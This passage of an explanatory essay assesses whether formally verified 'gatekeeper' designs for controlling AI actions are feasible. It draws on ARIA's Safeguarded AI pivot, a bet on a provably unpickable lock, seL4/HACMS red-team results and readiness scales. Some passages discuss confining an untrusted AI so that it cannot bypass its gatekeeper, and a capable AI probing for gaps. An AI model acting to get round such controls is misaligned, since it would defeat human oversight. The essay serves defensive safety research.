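Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general AI systems would soon gain many of the skills the strand was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" after Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody.

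The decision seems reasonable. A gatekeeper can accept a valid proof from any AI, not just one ARIA funded, and general models did become much better at proving things about code around that time. The teams had written proposals for the AI but hadn't built it yet, so the cancellation isn't evidence of whether it would have worked. But afterwards no team was responsible for getting an AI and a gatekeeper to work together from start to finish, which was the part of the plan that most needed testing.

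### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA then changed the applications strand too, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turning mainly to cybersecurity. In an earlier version of its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency explained that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA now considered the assumption false. If anyone can use a powerful AI through an ordinary chat window, a gatekeeper on the grid company's AI doesn't stop an attacker who uses a different AI.

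Ammann gave the related reason that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient to whatever AI people release.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals along their own wires, but many of these signals now travel over the internet, where attackers can reach them. HACMS, an American military programme, had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and he hoped AI would make such software faster and cheaper to produce. He also pointed out that people find out sooner whether something works in information technology than in other fields, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

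Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began, took over as director, and ARIA said the existing contracts and goals for the tools would not change. She published the revised plan in May 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and by then she wants tools that let large groups of AI agents write verified software, and some convincing examples of their use.

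The £18 million went to the tools, including a common mathematical language for describing systems that mix software, physical motion and chance, and a database that can reject changes that lack a valid proof. Other teams are working on ways for people to write and audit specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to rely mostly on the specifications and assumptions being right. The evidence on proofs that are easy to produce suggests much the same conclusion, so ARIA has probably moved the money towards the harder part of the problem.

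The latest call for proposals offers funding to "blue teams" that build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams must state which kinds of attack their proofs cover. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. These would be real demonstrations, but of something narrower than ARIA first intended. A verified firewall can block all connections that lack the right credentials without assessing whether they would do harm. The gatekeeper in the original plan was supposed to check the consequences of an AI's proposed actions.

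Others in the field have made a similar move. In late 2025, the newsletter "Progress in GSAI" (short for guaranteed safe AI) became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the 2024 paper but found it "very scifi", and saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody was doing. The word "guarantee" also seemed wrong to the writer, because the method would be one imperfect layer of defence among several.

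### What the application projects produced

ARIA let the first round of application projects finish. The one it has described in most detail is SAILS, a project on drug supply chains led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people working in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses for a gatekeeper. The team is now working with companies to build and test products.

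Suppose a hospital uses at most 40 doses of a drug a day, and a delivery takes at most 9 days to arrive. A program checks the stock every day and reorders when it falls to 400 doses or fewer. The hospital will still have more than 360 doses then and will use at most 360 before the delivery comes, so it can't run out. Interviews and models like those of SAILS could help establish these two limits. Somebody would still have to write the program and the proof for a real supply chain with thousands of products, and find out how often a delivery takes longer than 9 days.

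ARIA has not reported that SAILS or any other team has put such a system into use. The first round was meant to lay the groundwork, so this doesn't count against SAILS.

### How much the change of plan proves

ARIA never tested the three-part design, so its cancellation of the machine-learning strand was not a failed test. Faster AI progress would have made that strand look unnecessary whether or not the design works. The cancellation is therefore about equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the design works. ARIA's statement that its conviction in the vision was unchanged is also weak evidence, because a funder would usually say so when changing course.

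Supporters of the design can't count the programme as a success either. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper working in a safety-critical industry, and it has cancelled both the strand that would have developed the AI and the funding round most likely to have put it to use. The government's £59m in research funding shows only that it thought the idea was worth trying.

The change is most relevant to the last of the four feasibility questions, whether people would accept the tradeoffs of using the result. ARIA now doubts that countries will agree in time to require gatekeepers. If that's right, even a gatekeeper that works well might protect only the companies that chose to install one. But this is ARIA's forecast about politics, and a serious accident could change it quickly.

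ARIA could still return to the original idea in a smaller form. Ammann's plan lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. It describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof of their combined behaviour. In May 2026 she hadn't yet allocated all the money for applications and was considering another call for proposals in 2027. But the programme closes at the end of that year, so a new team would have very little time.

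### "Vaporware"

Hatfield-Dodds had supported research on guaranteed safe AI but turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper because he disagreed with its main claims. In an online discussion in early 2025, he called the agenda "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never releases. He said he would love to see a demonstration but didn't find "papers or posts full of details" compelling, however long people argued about them.

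Hatfield-Dodds was also frustrated that the claims seemed to change with the question. Advocates talked about closed and well-understood problems when asked whether the method was feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when asked why it was important. He admitted that these were often different advocates, so nobody was necessarily being inconsistent. Still, a reader who hears both answers could easily conclude that the feasible version is also the important one.

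Ben Goldhaber, who directed an AI safety workspace called FAR Labs, replied that "vaporware" was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old and nobody he knew of in the field had promised a significant project for 2024. Several researchers were deliberately working on concepts first, because they expected AI to make the building much easier soon. ARIA and others were also funding many projects that should serve as tests. He agreed there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said this was hardly Duke Nukem Forever, a video game that took about 14 years to come out.

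This was a good reply at the time. A year is very short for a new kind of engineering, and Goldhaber was right that AI would make the proofs easier. Tegmark (2025) reported in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* that by November 2025 his team was applying these methods to the messaging app Signal. But the reply gets weaker as time passes, and ARIA has since changed direction, so some of the tests Goldhaber was counting on won't happen as he expected.

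The lack of a demonstration is still only weak evidence against the design. Suppose that 30 per cent of workable research agendas would have produced one by now, and 5 per cent of unworkable ones. Someone who gave this agenda a 20 per cent chance of working would then lower it to about 16 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds can refuse to be persuaded by detailed papers because he thinks they don't show the design is possible, without thinking it is impossible.

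### The bet

By then Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber had already bet on the question. In August 2024, Goldhaber had posted a list of 14 suggested projects, also called *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), based on discussions with Steve Omohundro. The eighth was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt this, or that an attempt would fail during design or manufacture, or because somebody picked the lock. He called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach".

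One defender of the list declined to bet, explaining that the projects *should* happen, which is different from predicting that they will. Goldhaber accepted, and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the proof covers mechanical picking, and at least three matching copies of the lock exist.
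- If the lock exists by then, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker convention Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds.
- If nobody can tell whether the locks were really produced, or no expert has seriously tried to pick one, each of them gives half his stake to charity.

Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, since he thought even one verified lock would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a picker might bend a part a few hours into a challenge, so that nobody could continue. He also asked that the design allow at least a thousand different keys, and that pickers be able to study it in advance, as they can with ordinary locks. A member of the team that runs the LessWrong forum agreed to settle any disputes, probably by following his colleagues'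 majority vote.

At these stakes, Goldhaber needs a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent, to break even, ignoring cases where the money goes to charity. By April 2025 he put his chance below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work.

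Nobody had reported an attempt or a settlement in the discussion by July 2026. In early October less than three months remained before the first deadline, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. But if he wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. The $10,000 stake would probably not cover the cost of designing, verifying and making one, and neither man had promised to build it. The result would be slightly better evidence of how much the design's supporters want to test it on something physical.

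### Why a lock is a good test

A lock is small enough that a few people could build the whole verifier design for it, but they would still need a world model, a specification and a proof that fit together. Most front-door locks contain a row of spring-loaded pins. The right key lifts every pin to the correct height, which lets the lock turn. With five pins and six possible heights for each, there are 6⁵, or 7,776, possible keys.

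The world model might treat the parts as perfectly made. In that model, all the wrong pins resist equally when a picker tries to turn the lock, so the picker can't tell which pins are right until all five are. A proof could then show that picking the lock takes up to 7,776 tries. In a real lock, the holes for the pins are slightly out of line, so one pin jams before the others. A skilled picker can feel this, lift that pin until it gives, and move on to the next. That takes at most 5 × 6, or 30, tries, so the lock would open in minutes even though the proof is valid.

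Omohundro thought a better design could avoid this. The part of the lock that reads the key would be physically separate from the part that checks it, so nothing a picker could touch would reveal the right heights. Proving this would require a model of how forces travel between the two parts. The model would also have to include sudden impacts, because burglars can open many front doors by inserting a filed-down key and tapping it with a mallet.

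The specification is hard to write. Before the bet, someone asked whether using a custom-built device counts as picking, and suggested that it should unless the device is a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another person asked about an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable notches. Even without such a device, if a lock has the minimum of 1,000 possible keys and each takes five seconds to try, an unskilled person with an adjustable key can open it in at most 83 minutes. The specification therefore needs a time limit, or the design needs many more possible keys or a way to jam after several wrong ones.

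Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber made their bet without defining what counts as picking the lock. One participant argued that finding a good definition was a large part of the project, so the designers should have to propose one and the arbiter should judge it. Leaving the definition open makes the bet a better test, because a safety specification for AI would also have to be proposed and judged, but it means the two could disagree about the definition if anyone builds the lock.

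The challenge would then test the proof against a physical lock and people trying to pick it. If a picker got in, engineers could examine the lock to find out whether the metal had behaved in a way the world model excluded or the picker had done something the specification didn't cover. Either finding would help people design gatekeepers. If many experts failed despite having the design, that would be good evidence that the three parts can work together on a physical object, which a verified program running on a computer doesn't show.

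### What an unpickable lock would leave untested

Even so, the lock would face a much easier test than a gatekeeper for a powerful AI. The people trying to open it would have hand tools and perhaps a weekend, and experts who fail to find a gap in that time may not have looked long enough. A highly capable AI could search millions of possible manipulations in a simulation before touching the lock.

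A lock is also an unusually simple case. Its parts move in only a few ways, and its designers don't have to predict how a town will use electricity or how a patient will react to a drug. The bet sets no limit on price, so a $5,000 lock would satisfy the terms even though hardly anyone would buy it. A proof that a lock resists picking also doesn't prevent a burglar from breaking a window. Hatfield-Dodds made this point about AI in general, arguing that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around the AI.

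He suggested trying to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory instead. They would have to block unsafe outcomes but allow the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who develops ways to spread altered genes through wild populations and warns about engineered pandemics. A lock only has to accept the right key, but a gatekeeper in that laboratory would have to distinguish a dangerous experiment from one that could help prevent the same danger. The two experiments might use nearly identical methods.

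## What would show that a safety design is feasible

If experts tried and failed to pick a lock, we would learn a lot about the lock but only a little about a gatekeeper for a biology laboratory. Without waiting for one decisive test, the gatekeeper's designers can collect evidence that is easier to get, as long as nobody treats an answer to one of the four feasibility questions as an answer to all four.

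### Seven kinds of evidence

Engineers who want to show that a gatekeeper can safely decide when an AI may switch off a power line could offer seven kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example for the power grid | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of possibility | A proof that some method can calculate the highest load a switching plan could cause | Is the design possible in principle? |
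| A cost estimate that could have come out badly | A count of the steps the verifier needs for a real grid | Can someone build each component, at a cost someone will pay? |
| The hardest component working alone | A demand forecast whose limits hold on every day of a year the designers hadn't seen | Can someone build each component? |
| Two components working across their interface | A verifier that can use the forecast's limits and finish before the plan is due | Do the components work together? |
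| A small complete system | An AI, a forecast, a specification and a verifier running one village's supply for a month | Do the components work together? |
| Performance as scale grows | The same system with 10, 100 and 1,000 lines | Do they work together at the scale the job requires, and at what cost? |
| Survival under attack by outsiders | Hired attackers with the design documents trying to get a dangerous plan approved | Is the result safe in use? |

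A proof can permanently settle whether a design is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence that the design is feasible, because many possible designs never work.

Builders usually start with the parts they know how to make, so a project can look nearly finished before anyone has tried to solve its main problem. A programmer could write the gatekeeper's on-off switch in an afternoon, but producing a forecast that stays within its own limits is much harder. This is why demonstrating the hardest part multiplied the odds by ten in the earlier numerical example.

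Tests at several sizes can take little time and be very informative. Suppose a verifier needs one second for a grid with 10 lines. If the time grows with the square of the number of lines, 1,000 lines will take just under three hours. If it doubles with each extra line, 40 lines will take 34 years. A single test on 10 lines can't distinguish these cases, but adding a test on 14 lines can, because the verifier would take about 2 seconds in the first case and 16 in the second.

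Outsiders make better attackers because builders tend to test the situations they designed for. Even so, a failed attack shows only that those attackers didn't get in with the time and access they had. None of the seven shows that a grid company will buy the result. The best evidence of that is a signed contract from a customer who knows the price.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers already have a standard scale for this kind of progress. Stan Sadin, a researcher at the American space agency, devised the first version in 1974 with seven levels. In the 1990s NASA adopted nine, and industry and other government bodies now use them widely. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets a condition for completing each level, roughly as follows:

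- At levels 1 and 2, researchers publish the basic principles and then describe an application, including its feasibility and benefits.
- At level 3, calculations or experiments confirm predictions about the most important quantities.
- At levels 4 and 5, a rough version works in a laboratory and then in a simulation of its real surroundings.
- At levels 6 and 7, a prototype works under the critical conditions and then in the place where people will use it.
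- At levels 8 and 9, the finished product passes its tests and then does its job on a real mission.

A blueprint can take a design only as far as level 2, and a thousand-page blueprint takes it no further than a ten-page one. Rickover's academic reactor would also have stopped at level 2, at least for its cladding. The scale also shows that parts of a design can be at different levels even if they look equally developed in a diagram. LeCun's world model has probably reached level 4 for short movements of a robot arm, but the intrinsic cost that is meant to make the robot care about people is at level 2 at best.

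The scale works less well for AI safety than for spacecraft, because a readiness level applies only to the conditions tested. A heat shield meets much the same atmosphere on every flight. A gatekeeper that worked perfectly with this year's AI might be used with a much more capable one next year, and its builders would have to repeat the tests for the higher levels. The scale also doesn't require anyone to attack the technology.

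### Starting before the technology is ready

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits public spending for Congress and reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. It counts a technology as mature at level 7. In 2006 and 2007 it compared programmes whose critical technologies were all mature when development started with programmes in which some were not. Cost growth here means the increase in development costs since a programme's first full estimate.

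| | 2006 report | 2007 report |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes with data from the start of development | 30 | 37 |
| Share that started with mature technology | 10% | 16% |
| Cost growth with mature technology | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Cost growth with immature technology | 34.9% | 32.3% |
| Cost growth for programmes that met the Pentagon's looser standard, level 6 | 18.8% | 8.4% |

In the 2007 report, the programmes that started with mature technology were less than a month late on average, while the others were more than 20 months late.

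GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) also describes the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 meant to shoot down missiles. Its engineers had released about 94 per cent of the drawings for the prototype, so anyone judging by the drawings would have thought the programme almost complete, but only one of its seven critical technologies was mature. The laser itself had recently fired for more than 10 seconds at about 83 per cent of its intended power.

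The comparison has serious limits. Ten per cent of 30 programmes is three, and 16 per cent of 37 is about six, so one unusual programme could greatly change the average for mature technology. The figure for the looser standard fell by more than half in one year, which suggests these averages are unstable. The programme offices rated their own technologies, and GAO mostly didn't check the ratings.

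GAO also didn't try to separate the causes of cost growth. Programmes that start with mature technology may be less ambitious, and less ambitious programmes probably go over budget less often for other reasons too. Some of GAO's averages gave more weight to expensive programmes. In 2006 the cost of each finished weapon had risen by less than 1 per cent with mature technology and nearly 27 per cent without it. When GAO counted every programme equally, the figures were 2.8 and 19.8 per cent, a smaller but still large gap.

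These figures are good evidence that immature technology is correlated with overruns, but weaker evidence that it causes them. They also understate the problem for AI designs in one way, because the Pentagon had already judged these programmes promising enough to develop, whereas nobody has screened most AI blueprints.

### The seL4 kernel

The verified microkernel seL4 is the best example of a safety design that has passed most of these tests. It started as a specification and was later used on a helicopter that was attacked in flight. A *microkernel* is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. If it works, a faulty program can't interfere with the others.

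*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. The proof took 11 more, and the team spent another nine improving its proof tools. The proof established that the code does what its specification describes. Further proofs showed that a program can't change or read another program's data without permission. The kernel was also fast enough for practical use. It needed 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message, while a comparable unverified kernel needed 206.

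Of the seven kinds of evidence, this was the hardest component working alone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then decided to fund HACMS, a programme to protect vehicles from hackers. Fisher and colleagues, who ran it, say the existence of seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, was crucial to that decision because it suggested that HACMS had "some chance of succeeding".

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

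HACMS first hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to break into the unmodified vehicles. The red team had six weeks and all the source code, and it found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of a small quadcopter in mid-flight after crashing the operator's computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the seL4 team's own account, reports that the attackers could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot, or sent it wherever they liked. These early successes showed that the red team was good at its job, which makes its later failures much more meaningful.

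The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing about 80,000 lines of code to a high standard of assurance. They proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message without the right credentials. The red team tried for another six weeks and couldn't break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the computer that handled communications into two compartments, one for the verified software and one for an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera. They gave the red team complete control of the Linux compartment, as if an attack had already succeeded. In six weeks, the attackers destroyed the camera software but couldn't leave the compartment or disturb the flight.

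In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely and the pilot didn't touch the controls.

The ranking of evidence is a guide to how much each result shows, and engineers can collect the results in any order. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a log by the group behind seL4, for example, records a helicopter flight with the kernel in July 2015, a month before a demonstration on the much smaller quadcopter.

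### What the proof left out

The proofs and tests in HACMS depended on several assumptions:

- The hardware works correctly.
- Attackers can't physically reach the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues also excluded radio jamming, which can stop orders from arriving.
- The encryption is sound, so nobody can guess the keys.
- Nobody learns secrets by measuring how long operations take, which the kernel's proof doesn't rule out.
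- The program that sets up the compartments matches the mathematical model of it. The team had proved things about the model but not about the program itself.

Slides called *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) add that nobody had yet verified the code that starts the kernel, and that the proof used only a simplified model of some of the memory hardware. The tools also didn't prove that the whole helicopter was secure, so engineers still had to argue informally from the proven parts to that conclusion.

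CompCert shows why such lists matter. In 2011 John Regehr reported that his testing tool had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing its verified core found no bugs, while every other compiler he tested had bugs in the corresponding part. The proof was therefore very valuable, but users could rely on it only as far as its assumptions held.

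For AI safety, the main limit of HACMS is how little its specification covers. It restricts which program can use which memory and who can give orders, and the "world model" describes a processor. Even this specification was hard to write. Fisher and colleagues say that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct. The proofs also didn't cover whether an order was wise, and neither would the verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed. One proof guaranteed that the quadcopter would eventually act on any properly authenticated order that reached it, including a foolish one from its rightful operator.

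HACMS gives good reason to think that a small verified core can confine a much larger untrusted program. Engineers could use such a core to stop an AI from bypassing its gatekeeper, provided the AI can't exploit the hardware. That would be useful even if the gatekeeper sometimes misjudged consequences.

### The case for drawing it first

HACMS is also one of the best arguments for blueprints. Its engineers drew a diagram of the software components and the permitted connections between them, and a tool called CAmkES generated much of the code that joined the components. For one type of connection, it also generated a proof that the code behaved as the diagram required. seL4 prevented two components from communicating unless the engineers had drawn a connection between them, whereas in most block diagrams a missing arrow means only that nobody drew one.

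The diagram showed that only one component, which checked credentials, could send orders towards the flight computer. As long as that component worked, the camera software couldn't steer the aircraft, however badly it behaved. Readers could rely on the diagram because a verified kernel enforced the restrictions it showed.

A blueprint can also save money by letting readers find faults before anyone has built such a kernel. Byrnes's objection to LeCun's cost module cost much less than finding the same fault in a finished robot would have, and a careful reader could have noticed the missing dataset in one of the AI-written research proposals before anyone started work on it. Discouraging people from writing detailed proposals would therefore be a mistake.

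A description can sometimes prove that something is possible. In his 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. He then wrote out the rules for a universal machine, which can imitate any other such machine if that machine's rules are on its tape. Nobody had to build the universal machine to accept his conclusion, because whether a set of rules produces certain symbols is a mathematical question. Turing's table contained some mistakes, but later readers could correct them without changing the argument.

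The paper settled whether such a machine was possible in principle. It didn't explain how to store the symbols in a physical device, how fast the device would run or what it would cost. Engineers in Manchester first ran a program from electronic memory 12 years later. Instead of an endless tape, they had 1,024 bits on a cathode-ray tube.

K. Eric Drexler used descriptions more boldly in what he called *exploratory engineering*, which means designing things that nobody can make yet but whose behaviour existing science can predict. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he applied it to machines that would build products with atomic precision. He preferred stiff, diamond-like parts because their behaviour is easier to calculate, even though nobody knew how to make them. He also allowed wide margins for error. If a calculation shows that a part can withstand ten times the necessary force, the calculation can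 be quite inaccurate and the part will still be strong enough.

This is a reasonable way to argue that a machine could exist, but it does little to show how to build one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that chemistry would prevent machines from placing atoms as freely as Drexler hoped, and Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a design he had never proposed. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models. Nobody has yet built the general-purpose molecular factories Drexler described.

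Exploratory engineering is harder to apply to AI safety because it needs a science that predicts how the parts will behave. Physics predicts how a diamond rod will behave, and a programmer can often count the steps a verifier needs. But there is no established theory for predicting how wrong a model of human behaviour might be, so a designer can't calculate what a tenfold margin would be.

One working example is enough to show that a machine is possible, so Drexler could choose the designs that were easiest to analyse. But to show that a gatekeeper is safe, its designer has to show that it can handle whichever case an attacker chooses.

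### Reasons to fund and reasons to rely

A long shot can be worth funding, as the Atomic Energy Commission's five-year plan showed, even when it would be reckless to rely on it. Funders therefore don't need the same evidence as users, and can support early research before anyone can demonstrate a system. This addresses the worry that asking for demonstrations would leave researchers without the money to build one.

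Suppose a spare power line costs £2 million a year and would prevent a blackout that costs £400 million. A grid company that installs a gatekeeper might want to close the line to save money. This makes financial sense only if the chance of such a blackout without the line is below 0.5 per cent a year. A gatekeeper design with a 5 per cent chance of being feasible is far too uncertain to justify closing the line, but it could easily deserve a research grant.

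DARPA used both standards in HACMS. It funded the programme when there was some chance of success. The flight with a pilot on board and attackers already inside the aircraft's computer came only after the red team had repeatedly failed to break in.

GAO doesn't want the Pentagon to stop funding immature technology either. Its 2006 report praised companies that develop new technologies separately from products, because a technology project has to allow for surprises and delays while a product has to arrive on time. In 2026, GAO found that almost half the programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes had started with immature technologies. After reviewing 104 programmes, it recommended requiring programmes on such routes to start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

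Funders can still ask for evidence in proportion to the amount requested. A team that wants £50,000 might only need a cost estimate that could have shown the design to be too expensive. A team that wants £50 million should probably have shown that the hardest component works, or plan to spend the first few million finding out.

The decision is harder when people need protection before the evidence is ready. If a dangerous AI is already in use without a gatekeeper, a partly tested gatekeeper may be much better than none. Adding it makes sense as long as it doesn't cause new hazards and nobody uses it as a reason to remove another precaution or give the AI more power. The second condition is hard to keep, because companies that pay for a gatekeeper will usually want something in return.

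### Questions for a blueprint

Imagine that a company publishes a 120-page design called ClearTap. An AI would choose how much chlorine to add to a city's water, and a gatekeeper would approve only doses that provably keep the chlorine at every tap between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre. A city official could ask seven questions about it:

1. *Do the designers claim that this exact design works, or that some design like it could?* The company promises to install ClearTap in two years, so it is claiming that this design works.
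2. *Which component is hardest, and has anyone built it?* The world model has to predict the chlorine at every tap, although chlorine disappears faster in warm water and old iron pipes. Nobody has built it. The document devotes two pages to it and 30 to the control-room screens.
3. *What passes between the components, how accurately and how quickly?* Sensors send a reading every five minutes, but the document doesn't give their margin of error. A reading of 3.9 milligrams could therefore be over the limit.
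4. *What result would have made the designers give up?* They tested a trial verifier on 50 pipes and it took two seconds. They hadn't set a limit beforehand, and one result doesn't show how long it would take for the city's 40,000 pipes.
5. *What does the guarantee assume?* It assumes that the city's map of its pipes is correct and that the chlorine pump delivers exactly the dose it receives.
6. *Who has tried to break it?* Only the company's own staff have looked for faults, and they looked at the document.
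7. *What would people stop doing if they relied on it?* The city would stop collecting water samples by hand, which is how it would discover an error in the map.

The official could reasonably pay for a trial of the world model in one district, using a year of old samples that the company hasn't seen. If the model's predictions were good, the official could then pay for a test of the verifier on 100 and 200 pipes. The city should keep collecting samples in the meantime.
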